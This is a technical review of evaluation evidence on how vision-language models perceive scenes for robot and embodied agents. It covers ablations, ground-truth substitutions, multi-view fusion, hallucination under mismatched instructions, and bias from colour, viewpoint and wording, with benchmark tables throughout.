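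*DO-Bench* (2026) tested InternVL2.5 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on full images, partial images and close crops, using prompts that set up increasingly strong contextual expectations. The close crops reduced how often the models denied that an object was present. But stronger expectations raised that rate at every level of cropping, and for most models the increase was about the same at each level.

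A simple test for language habits, similar to a text-only baseline, replaces the image with a plain grey one. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) ran this test on up to 14 models. The more capable ones used the image correctly for left and right, but relied on habit for above and below. On some questions about which object is farther from the camera, they scored below chance and did better with the grey image, so the real image was steering them towards the wrong answer. B depends on this kind of judgement to tell whether the cup is in front of the box or behind it. The same models answered other kinds of depth question correctly, such as distances in metres, so the failure doesn't extend to all depth judgements.

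This paper also weakens the case for probes, because the relation that the probes read most easily was the one for which the models' answers depended least on the image. Similarly, Zhang found that removing or strengthening the signal that the probe had read at the answer position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A successful probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model may be using something else to answer.

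### Which repairs the evidence supports

If the encoder loses the detail, the fix is a better encoder or a higher resolution. Higher resolution can help when a cup covers less than one token, but it does not always help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on images with hidden content, and the models found the content after the images were shrunk, apparently because at full size their attention went to background detail.

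If the language model fails to use what the encoder recorded, training should fix much of the problem, and there is good evidence that it does. Zhang identified 16 to 32 attention heads that compare the two images. Training only these heads, 0.02% of the parameters, raised scores on matching parts of different objects by 25 to 28 points. *DepthLM* trained a VLM to estimate distances using ordinary text answers, without changing the architecture, and got more than twice the accuracy of most advanced VLMs. Much of the difficulty had been telling the model which pixel the question was about and handling different cameras. A training reward for correct answers, as in *Ego to World*, should work the same way, but it can't recover detail that never reached the language model.

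External tools such as a detector and a depth camera can supply the cup's position whether the VLM failed to record it or failed to use it. The model still has to act on what the tools return, and the evidence is encouraging when they return text. In the block-counting test, Qwen3.5-27B named the most common colours correctly 99.4% of the time when its counts were exactly right and included in the prompt, compared with 40.8% from images of the same objects.

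### From small open models to robots

Almost everything known about these internal failures comes from open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because the companies do not release the weights. Larger models may lose information in different places. In Zhang's tests on exact copies, the gap between probe and answer shrank when Qwen3-VL grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. But *DiploMat* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which reliance on prior expectations did not fall with size.

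Yang and colleagues provide the most direct link to robots, because they both probed the open models and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks. In November 2026, on the 48 tasks that every model attempted, the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded 22.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0% and GPT-6 Astra 54.2%. The open models' failures matched the probe results. Of the 18 models, 17 got movements right more often than rotations. When a prompt described a rotation, the models' internal vectors encoded that something had happened to the object but not its new orientation. The models tended to answer as if any rotation were a half-turn, so they would say the handle of a mug turned by 90 degrees pointed the opposite way.

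GPT-6 Astra's higher score could mean that it handles rotations better, or that it plans better and recovers from more mistakes. The scenes were also synthetic. The probes were linear, so they could have missed information that a model encodes nonlinearly.

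## Experiments that remove or replace the model's perception

A probe can detect the soup in a VLM's vectors, but this doesn't show that the robot's behaviour depends on that information. To test whether it does, researchers keep the task fixed, change what the agent can see or which part of the system handles perception, and compare success rates. If robot B clears the table as often with its lens covered as with it open, the camera isn't contributing to its success rate on this task, however well B's VLM describes photographs.

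Removing an agent's images shows how much its performance depends on them, while giving it a perfect description of the scene shows how much performance it loses by misreading them. An agent that perceives well but plans poorly would do much worse without images but barely improve with a perfect description.

### Taking the images away

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 simulated household tasks in which the right plan depends on what the agent sees. In one task, the agent must drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty and full or empty, and the sink may hold objects that must be removed before the tap will run. The simulator places the agent in front of any object it asks for and handles the gripping, so most failures come from seeing or planning. At each turn, the model receives images from before and after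 its last action, along with a list of past actions marked "success" or "failure". It then writes a complete plan, but the software carries out only the first step.

In the text-only version, the model gets everything except the images. In the March 2026 results, scores fell from 76.5% to 36.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 72.5% to 35.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 71.3% to 25.0% for GPT-5.2.

An agent can score 36% without images partly because it can wash every dish in case it is dirty, though this takes some extra steps. It also learns from the success and failure marks, since a failed attempt to drink suggests that the mug is empty. Tupini and colleagues varied these marks, either removing them or adding the reason for each failure.

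| Model | Input | No feedback (%) | Success or failure (%) | Failures explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | Images | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
| | Text only | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Images | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| | Text only | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | Images | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 |
| | Text only | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

An explanation such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean" describes part of the scene, so it can substitute for an image. With explanations, Qwen3-VL-235B did about as well without images as with them. Kimi-K2.5 still lost 25 points without images, so it was using visual information that the explanations lacked. A text-only baseline's score therefore depends on how much the text reveals about the scene, and a benchmark with helpful error messages will make vision look less important than it is.

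Yang, Chen and colleagues (February 2025) ran GPT-4o with and without images on four kinds of task in *EmbodiedBench*, a benchmark of 1,128 simulated tasks.

| Task | With images (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| Rearranging objects | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Navigation in small steps | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| Controlling a robot arm | 28.9 | 16.2 |

In the household chores, the agent can call a skill such as "find an apple", and the simulator returns the reason an action failed, for example that the agent is already holding something. Removing this feedback lowered GPT-4o's score on the basic chores by 10 points, while removing the images did not lower its score on the full set of chores. In the navigation tasks, the agent itself has to choose each small step and turn, and the text it receives includes little more than whether the step worked.

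Yang and colleagues also sorted the errors in 110 of GPT-4o's failed episodes, 60 from the chores and 50 from the robot arm. They classified each error by where it arose in the model's written output. They counted a wrong description of the image as a perception error, a wrong reflection on past actions as a reasoning error, and a wrong plan as a planning error. On the chores, 55% of errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and 4% in perception, which fits the text-only result. On the robot arm, 44% were in planning and 33% in perception.

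The low figure for the chores is weak evidence about GPT-4o's perception, because these tasks rarely test it. The boundaries between the error categories are also uncertain. Most planning errors on the robot arm were inaccurate gripper positions and angles, which a model could get wrong by misperceiving the object's orientation.

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of this kind, gives the agent much less information in text. It tested ten VLMs on 870 simulated household tasks in October 2026. After each action, the agent gets images and a message that the call has finished, but isn't told whether the action worked. Instructions such as "clean the dishware that needs cleaning" don't specify which dishes are dirty, so the agent has to find out. People solved 95.4% of the tasks.

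| Model | Images (%) | Written captions (%) | Black images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.7 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |

With black images, GPT-6 Astra carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% with normal images. An agent can infer much of the procedure from the instruction alone. On a test that gave credit for each correct action, a blind agent would therefore score more than half as high as a sighted one.

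The captions recovered only a small part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra wrote them without seeing the instruction, so a caption might mention the plates on the counter but omit the dirt on one of them. Any pipeline that describes the scene before receiving the instruction has this weakness, so the result does not show that text in general is a poor substitute for images.

### Changing one cue in the picture

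Smaller interventions can show which visual detail a model relies on. In AsgardBench's simulator, an object the agent is holding floats at the bottom of the image and can look as if it is resting on a counter. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over it. Without the hand, all six models did worse. GLM-4.6V fell from 30.6% to 15.7%, Qwen3-VL-235B from 32.4% to 24.1% and Kimi-K2.5 from 68.8% to 61.4%. In one case, a model mistook the coffee mug it was holding for a mug on the dining table, and a plan based on that mistake starts with picking up a mug the agent already holds.

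Tupini and colleagues had to reword the prompt for the version without a hand, which may explain some of the change. They also helped the models in ways they did not test separately, such as moving slices of bread slightly apart so that a sliced loaf looks sliced. The models would therefore score lower on the simulator's original images.

Removing the image from before the last action had less consistent effects. In the full AsgardBench results, four of the eight models tested scored lower without it, including GLM-4.6V (by 7.5 points) and GPT-4o (by 5.1 points). But Gemini 3 Pro rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 1.3 points, and two weak models rose slightly. Gemini's gain is about seven of 108 tasks and could be chance. The AsgardBench paper concludes that performance falls without the earlier image, but there is no good evidence that the strongest models needed it.

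More visual input did not always help in EmbodiedBench (2025). Adding images from earlier steps or from a second camera made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet perform worse. Drawing labelled boxes around objects helped in the robot arm tasks, where removing them cut GPT-4o's success on basic tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%. Similar boxes lowered success in navigation, perhaps because they covered parts of the image that the model needed to find a path.

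More recent agents can benefit from a second view. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a harness that gives a VLM several spatial views of a simulated house, succeeded on 64.6% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 48.0% without the bird's-eye map and 49.6% without the overhead view. Removing only the map's annotations, such as the agent's past path or places still to explore, lowered the rate by 7 to 9 points. Part of the map's benefit therefore comes from recording where the agent has been, which is more a form of memory than of perception.

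### Supplying a correct description

The opposite experiment gives the agent ground-truth scene information from the simulator. When Wei and colleagues added the true states and relations of every visible object to the input of all ten models, success rose by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. When they instead told the agent whether its last action had achieved its intended effect, success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 points.

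Removing GPT-6 Astra's images lowers its score by 36 points, while giving it a correct list of what is in view raises its score by about two. This is what we would expect if the agent perceived scenes well and failed for some other reason, but the list has limits. It covers only visible objects, so it can't help an agent that never looks in the sink. The agent must also draw the right conclusion from it. If the agent tries to turn off a tap and the list still describes the tap as running, the agent could infer that the action failed. Telling the models directly that an action failed helps more than the list does, which suggests that they often don't make this inference. Wei and colleagues caution that the two kinds of help reveal different amounts of information, so the results don't show whether perception or judging outcomes is the bigger problem.

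*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a different simulator. Giving agents true scene descriptions did not significantly improve success, and the paper concludes that advanced VLMs already see well enough. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent with poor perception will still fail with better information about the scene if it also stops too early or plans badly. The kind of information matters too. The descriptions in these two studies mostly cover what objects are and how they relate. In *RoboARC*, where parts have to fit within millimetres, GPT-6 Astra solved twice as many tasks with the simulator's full record as with its own sensors.

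Researchers can also replace the agent's perception and then degrade its output by a known amount. In *PRISM* (2026), a perception module turns each image into a list of visible objects for the rest of the agent. With GPT-5.2 and perfect lists, the agent succeeded on 74.0% of 45 tasks. Success fell to 72.0% with 20% of the objects dropped at random and to 64.0% with 40% dropped. It was 62.0% when a VLM wrote the lists.

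PRISM attributes the VLM's poor result to systematic errors, which is plausible. If the software drops a cup from each list independently with a probability of 40%, the cup will be missing from three lists in a row only 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the time, so the agent soon learns that it is there. A VLM that mistakes the cup for a bowl may do so in every image. The VLM's lists did no better than lists with 40% of the objects missing, but the gap between 64.0% and 62.0% is about one task in 45, which is too small to show that they did worse.

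### Moving the fusion out of the model

Another experiment design keeps the images the same and varies how much of the work the VLM does. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared the planner, formalizer and perceiver roles on stacked blocks. Each problem gives front and side photographs of a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and the system has to produce a valid sequence of moves between them. There are six sets of 110 problems each, including one where a block in front hides the block that actually supports another, so neither view is enough alone.

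| Scene | Gemma-4-31B: planner (%) | Formalizer (%) | Perceiver (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: planner (%) | Formalizer (%) | Perceiver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, ambiguous depth | 1 | 0 | 97 | 73 | 71 | 100 |
| 6 blocks | 82 | 62 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 blocks | 56 | 20 | 86 | 81 | 95 | 100 |
| 20 blocks | 2 | 2 | 22 | 29 | 93 | 100 |
| 40 blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 89 | 90 |
| 100 blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 84 |

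The third model, Qwen3.5-122B, gives the clearest comparison. It solved every ordinary six-block problem in all three roles. On the six-block problems with ambiguous depth, it solved 95% as perceiver but none as planner or formalizer. Planning is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the number of blocks is the same. The two views conflict in the ambiguous problems, and in the perceiver role software handles that conflict.

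The software's bonus for blocks whose neighbours are not in dispute can settle a conflict that the weights alone leave tied. Suppose a yellow block stands at the corner of an L. Behind it, a green block rests on a white one, and beside it, a blue block rests on a pink one. From the front, yellow hides white, so green seems to rest on yellow. From the side, yellow hides pink, so blue seems to rest on yellow. The two views together report four contacts, each with a weight of 2:

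- green on yellow (front view)
- blue on pink (front view)
- blue on yellow (side view)
- green on white (side view)

"Green on yellow" and "green on white" have equal weight, so a bonus breaks the tie. A contact gets the bonus once for each of its blocks that has at most one reported neighbour above and one below. The bonus is one more than the total weight of all the contacts, here 1 + 8 = 9. Yellow does not qualify because two different blocks are reported on top of it across the views, and green and blue do not because each has two reported supports. White and pink qualify, so "green on white" and "blue on pink" each score 11, while the false contacts stay at 2. Without the bonus, success on the ambiguous scenes fell from 97% to 80% for Gemma, from 95% to 79% for Qwen and from 100% to 83% for Gemini.

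The perceiver role differs from the other roles in several ways at once. The VLM looks at one view at a time, it answers with a simple list of stacks, and the software has a built-in rule that a block can rest on only one thing. To test whether the other roles failed because they lacked this rule, Nguyen and colleagues added similar rules to their prompts. The two open models still solved at most 3% of the ambiguous problems as planner or formalizer. It remains unclear whether the models fail to reconcile two images specifically or two accounts of any kind. Giving a VLM the perceiver's written lists and asking it to resolve the conflicts would help distinguish these explanations.

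Better fusion cannot make up for poor descriptions. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 13% of the ambiguous problems in the perceiver role and none in the other two roles.

### How small errors multiply

One wrong block is enough to spoil a plan, so a modest error rate per block can become a large one per problem. Each ambiguous problem has two arrangements of six blocks, which makes 12 placements, or 1,320 over the 110 problems. The front and side views disagreed on 412 of these, or 31%, and one of the two was always right. That is about 3.75 conflicts per problem. If a model picks the right view with probability a, and its choices are independent, then

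chance of settling every conflict in a problem = a^3.75

| Model and role | Picks the right view (%) | Predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, formalizer | 92.9 | 76 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, planner | 91.4 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemma and Qwen, planner or formalizer | 49.9 to 61.4 | 7 to 16 | 0 to 1 |
| All three models, perceiver | 99.8 to 100 | 99 to 100 | 95 to 100 |

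The simple formula comes close for Gemini. A model that resolves more than nine in ten conflicts correctly still fails more than a quarter of the problems. The planner doesn't write down an arrangement, so Nguyen and colleagues had to infer one from its moves, which covered only 64% of the placements. Its match with the formula is therefore partly luck. The formalizer's shortfall is easier to explain, because its accuracy leaves out blocks that it failed to place, and those also spoil a plan.

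For the open models, the formula predicts 8 to 18 solved problems out of 110, but the models solved none or one. Errors clustered in a few hard problems would not explain this, because they would leave more problems free of errors. Always relying on the same camera could explain it. In the L-shaped example, the front view is right about blue and wrong about green, so a model that always relied on the front view would settle half the conflicts correctly and still get every such arrangement wrong. Mistakes on blocks that the views did not disagree about could also explain the gap, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations.

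In scenes with 100 blocks, the open models had a different weakness as perceivers. The placements they reported were mostly correct, with a precision of 92.3% for Gemma and 77.1% for Qwen, but they recovered only 9.7% and 5.1% of the true placements. Gemini recovered 98.9%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the open models' low recall as a limit on how completely a model can list a scene, but acknowledge that the image size may also be responsible. They shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves at most about 26 by 26 pixels per block, and the model has to read a number on each block.

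Gemini's errors are not independent here either, but this time it solved more problems than independence would predict. If it included each of a problem's 200 placements independently with probability 0.989, it would include all of them in about 11% of problems (0.989^200), yet it solved 84%. Its omissions must be concentrated in a few problems, probably because all 110 problems are pairs drawn from the same 11 arrangements. Each arrangement appears in 20 problems, so if Gemini had misread just one and read the other ten perfectly, it would have solved 90 of the 110 problems, or 82%. The test is therefore closer to 11 independent observations than to 110.

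### Adding a scene graph

*ESCA*, a pipeline by Huang and colleagues, adds a stage that gives the planner a short scene graph. They tested it in 2025 on the four kinds of task in EmbodiedBench, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, InternVL2.5-38B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They also tested a version with only an ordinary object detector, to control for the benefit of marking objects in the image. The table gives the average over the four models.

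| Task | Model alone (%) | With a detector (%) | With ESCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rearranging objects | 42.3 | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| Navigation | 46.1 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| Robot arm | 14.8 | 19.4 | 23.8 |

ESCA raised every model's score on every kind of task, though in several cases by less than two points. On average, the detector alone accounted for between two-fifths and three-quarters of the gain. On the robot arm, ESCA also used the objects' true 3D coordinates to outline them, so the improvement there comes from naming objects correctly and doesn't show whether ESCA helps find them. ESCA's summary also includes an analysis of how past actions led to the current scene, which goes beyond perception.

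The navigation gains are hard to trust because GPT-4o's baseline score differs between sources. GPT-4o alone scored 51.3% in ESCA's tests, compared with 57.7% in the original EmbodiedBench results. The two sets of scores agree on four of the five groups of navigation tasks, but on the longest tasks GPT-4o scored 23.3% in ESCA's tests and 55.0% in EmbodiedBench's. Huang and colleagues report that InternVL with ESCA overtook GPT-4o at navigation with 51.7%, which is true only against the lower GPT-4o score.

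They also went through 60 navigation tasks by hand and found that perception errors made up 69% of InternVL's errors without ESCA and 30% with it. Over the same change, InternVL's success rose only from 47.3% to 51.7%. If those shares apply to all its failures, then out of 100 attempts:

| Outcome | Without ESCA | With ESCA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47 | 52 |
| Failure through perception | 36 | 14 |
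| Failure for another reason | 16 | 34 |

About 22 perception failures disappeared, but only about four more attempts succeeded. In most of the others, the agent apparently found the kettle but failed to reach it, for instance because it chose the wrong steps or hit something. The drop in failures labeled as perception errors may also exaggerate the improvement, because a reviewer who knows that the prompt contained a correct description is less likely to blame perception for a wrong turn.

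## Experiments that change the scene or the wording

Researchers can also keep the agent the same and change one thing about its task, such as an object's colour, the camera's position or the phrasing of the instruction. If performance falls, the agent depended on that detail. Some of these changes make the task harder for any agent, since a robot sees less in a dark kitchen. Others should make no difference, such as replacing "the cup is left of the plate" with "the plate is right of the cup".

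### Instructions that do not fit the scene

Suppose somebody tells robot B to put the spoon in the tub, and the table has no spoon. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested how often models plan with such objects anyway. The models received an instruction and a text list of the objects in a simulated home, with the states each object can have. They had to write formal goals, such as "soap inside washing machine". The main measure is the object hallucination rate:

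C_O = objects in the output that are not in the scene / all objects in the output

If B's goals mention the plate, the bowl, the cup and a spoon, C_O is 25%. The state hallucination rate, C_S, is the equivalent measure for states, and it counts only states outside the allowed set. It would miss an ordinary mistake like taking a full bowl for an empty one, because "empty" is a state that bowls can have.

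Chakraborty and colleagues made 2,574 mismatched prompts by changing either the instruction or the list. The table gives C_O in VirtualHome, one of their two simulators.

| Model | No mismatch (%) | Instruction mentions an extra object (%) | A needed object is missing (%) | Objects have new names (%) | Objects come from an unrelated scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
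| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

State hallucinations stayed rarer than object hallucinations. GPT-4o's rate was 1.2% without a mismatch and at most 2.0% with one, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 1.2% to at most 8.7%. Object hallucination rates were lower in the BEHAVIOR simulator, where instructions name each object to move, than in VirtualHome. VirtualHome instructions such as "write an email" require the model to work out which objects it needs.

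Some of these hallucinations are harmless. A model that wrote "bucket" when the list said "pail" was counted as inventing an object. So was a model that wrote a goal of not touching a printer after an instruction warned it not to bump into a printer that wasn't there. A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a plan is good. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower, which didn't count as a hallucination because the shower was on the list.

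Nearly all of these tests used text, so they measure whether a model checks an instruction against a list of objects, not whether it recognizes objects in an image. In a small test with images, three open VLMs received instructions that mentioned an extra object. Qwen-VL-7B included that object in its output 31.8% of the time with the image alone, 30.3% with the list alone and 24.4% with both. The other two models also did best with both.

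Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, using newer models and 1,250 real images from robot datasets. The model should decline or ask for clarification on all 6,069 instructions, for reasons such as a missing object, several objects that fit the description, or an impossible action. In May 2026 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6%. This suggests that the models can often recognise a bad instruction but try to carry it out by default.

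A model that refused everything would score 100% on infeasible instructions, so the test needs feasible ones too. *VLN-NF* (2026) does this for navigation by pairing each instruction whose target exists with one whose target doesn't, keeping the building, starting point and target room the same. A robot can also refuse too soon, as robot A would if it declined to fetch the cup without looking behind the cereal box.

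### Colour and viewpoint

*RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) varied what a simulated robot arm sees while it tries to grasp one object. Its 2,127 task instances cover 141 object colours, 21 camera positions, small camera rotations and a range of distances. GPT-4o and then human reviewers screened the scenes so that the object was always in clear view. The study tested three systems: π0 (an earlier version of π0.5), MOKA (in which a VLM works with a separate object detector), and a bare VLM with a simple rule for moving the arm.

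The bias coefficient is the standard deviation of the success rate across colours (or camera positions) divided by the average success rate. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time from one camera position and 30% from another, the average is 60%, the standard deviation is 30 points and the coefficient is 50%.

Chance affects this measure as well as colour, because Liu and colleagues ran each instance only five times. If colour made no difference and every run succeeded with probability p, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about √((1 − p)/(5p)). The last column applies this formula to the published success rates.

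| System | What varied | Success (%) | Bias coefficient (%) | Expected from chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA with GPT-4o | Colour | 23.9 | 134.5 | 80 |
| | Camera position | 68.2 | 40.3 | 31 |
| | Small camera rotations | 71.7 | 28.4 | 28 |
| | Distance | 70.5 | 28.7 | 29 |
| π0 | Colour | 53.9 | 37.6 | 41 |
| | Camera position | 30.2 | 84.9 | 68 |
| | Small camera rotations | 57.8 | 36.8 | 38 |
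| | Distance | 44.2 | 52.9 | 50 |

Colour clearly affects MOKA, and camera position affects π0 and, somewhat, MOKA. The other coefficients are about what chance would produce if the five runs are independent. π0 had an advantage here because it trained on demonstrations from the same simulator.

Liu and colleagues conclude that viewpoint is the most important factor, but their results don't consistently support this. When they varied colour and camera position together, with ten runs per combination, the relative sensitivity to the two factors changed for all three systems. MOKA, now using Qwen-VL-Max as its VLM, had been more sensitive to colour and became more sensitive to position. π0 had been more sensitive to position and became slightly more sensitive to colour. The bare VLM had also been more sensitive to colour, but became about equally sensitive to both. The joint test used only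 one object position, one shape and one phrasing, which may explain the difference.

The joint test also measured how the two factors interact. Liu and colleagues computed the bias coefficient for colour at each camera position, then measured how much it varied between positions. If the coefficient were 40% from the front and 120% from above, each value would be 40 points from the mean of 80%, and the interaction would be 40/80, or 50%. Across the three systems, the effect of colour varied by an average of 57.1% between positions, and the effect of position varied by 29.5% between colours. MOKA was the exception, with 42.4% for colour and 51.0% for position. A robot that grasps a grey cup as reliably as a red one from one side of the table may therefore do much worse with the grey cup from the other side.

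MOKA's trouble with colour came partly from its two models using words differently. Its VLM described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and the detector then had to find the block from that phrase. When Liu and colleagues swapped the VLM's colour word for a similar one, the detector was noticeably more confident in 17.8% of cases. They therefore added a grounding step before the robot acts, in which a VLM lists the visible objects and their attributes, checks whether the instruction is ambiguous and rewrites it, for example from "stack the cube" to "put the small red cube on the larger cube". This cut MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5%. It helped the other two systems less, which fits the explanation, since neither passes a phrase to a separate detector.

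### Poor light, reflections and clutter

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 7,183 questions about images that are hard to read for physical reasons. It sorts these difficulties into four groups: materials (such as glass and glossy reflections), viewpoint, lighting, and geometry (such as occlusion, stacks and clutter). Blur is not one of the groups, and Wu and colleagues argue that software-added blur and noise only partly reflect what robots encounter.

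The best evidence comes from paired comparisons. Wu and colleagues used image generators to add one disturbance, such as a patch of glare, to ordinary images, then asked the same question about the original and edited versions. Human annotators checked the edits.

| Model family | Original image (%) | Disturbed image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
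| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The strongest model family's performance dropped the most. Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 dropped very little, but their performance was already so low that it could hardly drop further, so their small drops are not evidence of robustness.

The paired results leave out GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, which scored 46.2% and 44.8% on the whole benchmark, below the 58.1% of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B. These scores probably understate what the two models can do. About 61% of the questions ask for a point or a box, and half of the combined score for these tasks depends on boxes that reach an IoU of 0.95. A box around the 60-pixel cup would fail if it were two pixels too far to one side. GPT-5.5's boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 in 80.3% of cases but 0.95 in only 15.0%. On multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, it scored 80.3%, the highest of all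 16 models. Every model also had to answer within 64 tokens, which may hurt models that reason at length first.

It is less clear which disturbance lowers scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 58.3% on images with occlusion, 41.8% on images that were too dark overall and 21.8% on stacked objects. But each category has different images and a different mix of questions, so the questions about stacked objects may be harder. Breaking down the paired results by disturbance would show which one lowers scores the most.

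Wu and colleagues also tried repairing the image. Their system identifies the problem, has an image editor correct it (for example by brightening a dark scene), and gives a VLM both versions. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. An editor can also change the evidence, and some answers went from right to wrong. A robot has the safer option of switching on a light or moving its camera, but a test on stored images can't measure that.

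Lettering in view can mislead an agent too, whether it is on a sign, a label or the cereal box.

### The same question in other words

In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models using 4,032 pictures of two objects side by side on a table and eight ways of asking which object was on the left or right. When shown the objects one at a time, the models could name them with at least 96% accuracy.

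| What the prompt asks for | Llama 3.2 (%) | Idefics2 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A left or right of B? | 98 | 85 | 51 |
| Is this statement true or false? | 86 | 95 | 50 |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86 | 84 | 16 |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| Fill both blanks in "The ... is to the left of the ..." | 26 | 39 | 36 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first four, so Llama 3.2 did worse than chance at picking out a false statement, even though it answered the plain question about the same picture almost perfectly. When a text description replaced the picture, Llama 3.2 got 85% on choosing a false statement and 96% on filling both blanks, so the instructions themselves were not the main obstacle.

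Smaller changes, such as the order of the options, also affected accuracy. When A was on the left, the models averaged 89% accuracy on "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" and 66% with the two directions swapped. The swap had the opposite effect when the question was about B, so the models did better when the correct direction came first. Khemlani and colleagues tested whether models simply repeat the first option by adding "inside of" to the list, and putting it first did not lower accuracy. The models may rule out an absurd option and still tend to choose the earlier of two plausible ones.

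InstructBLIP had a cruder bias. It completed "A is to the ... of B" correctly 92% of the time and "B is to the ... of A" 12% of the time, which means it answered "left" about nine times in ten regardless of the picture. Testing only the first sentence would have made the model look highly accurate.

These models are now old, and newer tests do not repeat the experiment. *SpatiaLab* (February 2026) found that models scored 10 to 25% lower when they had to answer freely instead of choosing from options, so the form of the question still matters. In *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026), GPT-5.4 got 42.9% of questions about spatial relations right, while people got 88.6%. This shows a continuing weakness with relations, but the test never varied the wording, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 contradicts itself when somebody rephrases the question.

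### Scenes in which only one task makes sense

A robot can appear to follow instructions while barely using them. If every training scene with a cereal box on the table ends with the plate in the tub, the robot can learn to move the plate whenever it sees the box. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, argue that many high scores come from scenes like this. They measure the problem with scene entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the task once the starting scene is known:

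H = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those that show task t. If the table always goes with one task, H is 0 bits. With four equally common tasks, it is 2 bits. Guo and colleagues' benchmark has 75 tasks in six starting scenes and an entropy of 3.78 bits. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, averages 0.88 bits. Two of its four parts have an entropy of 0 and a third has 0.20, but the fourth has 3.32, so the criticism applies only to the first three.

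Guo and colleagues trained nine systems that output movements directly, including π0 and π0.5, on 3,750 demonstrations. They then swapped objects around, changed the instruction to a new combination of familiar words, or did both. The training demonstrations included every movement the tests required. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object or follows the right route, even if it then drops something. The table shows the published intent scores, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

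| System | As in training | Objects swapped | New wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92 | 56 | 39 | 36 |
| π0 | 94 | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| π0.5 with no instruction | 15 | 8 | 14 | 12 |

The bottom row shows that the benchmark works as intended, because a robot without an instruction can't tell which task to perform. The robots seem to have learned each instruction as a label for a memorised movement. In the tasks about spatial relations, π0 scored 98.2 on the training layout and 0.0 after the objects swapped places. A robot would get these scores if it kept reaching for the place where the block to the right of the red ball was during training.

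Rewording lowered performance even more in one group of tasks, where the robot had to move a coloured slab along a certain route. The new instruction replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which means the same route in this benchmark. π0.5's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 0.0%, and no system completed more than 2.0% of the reworded tasks.

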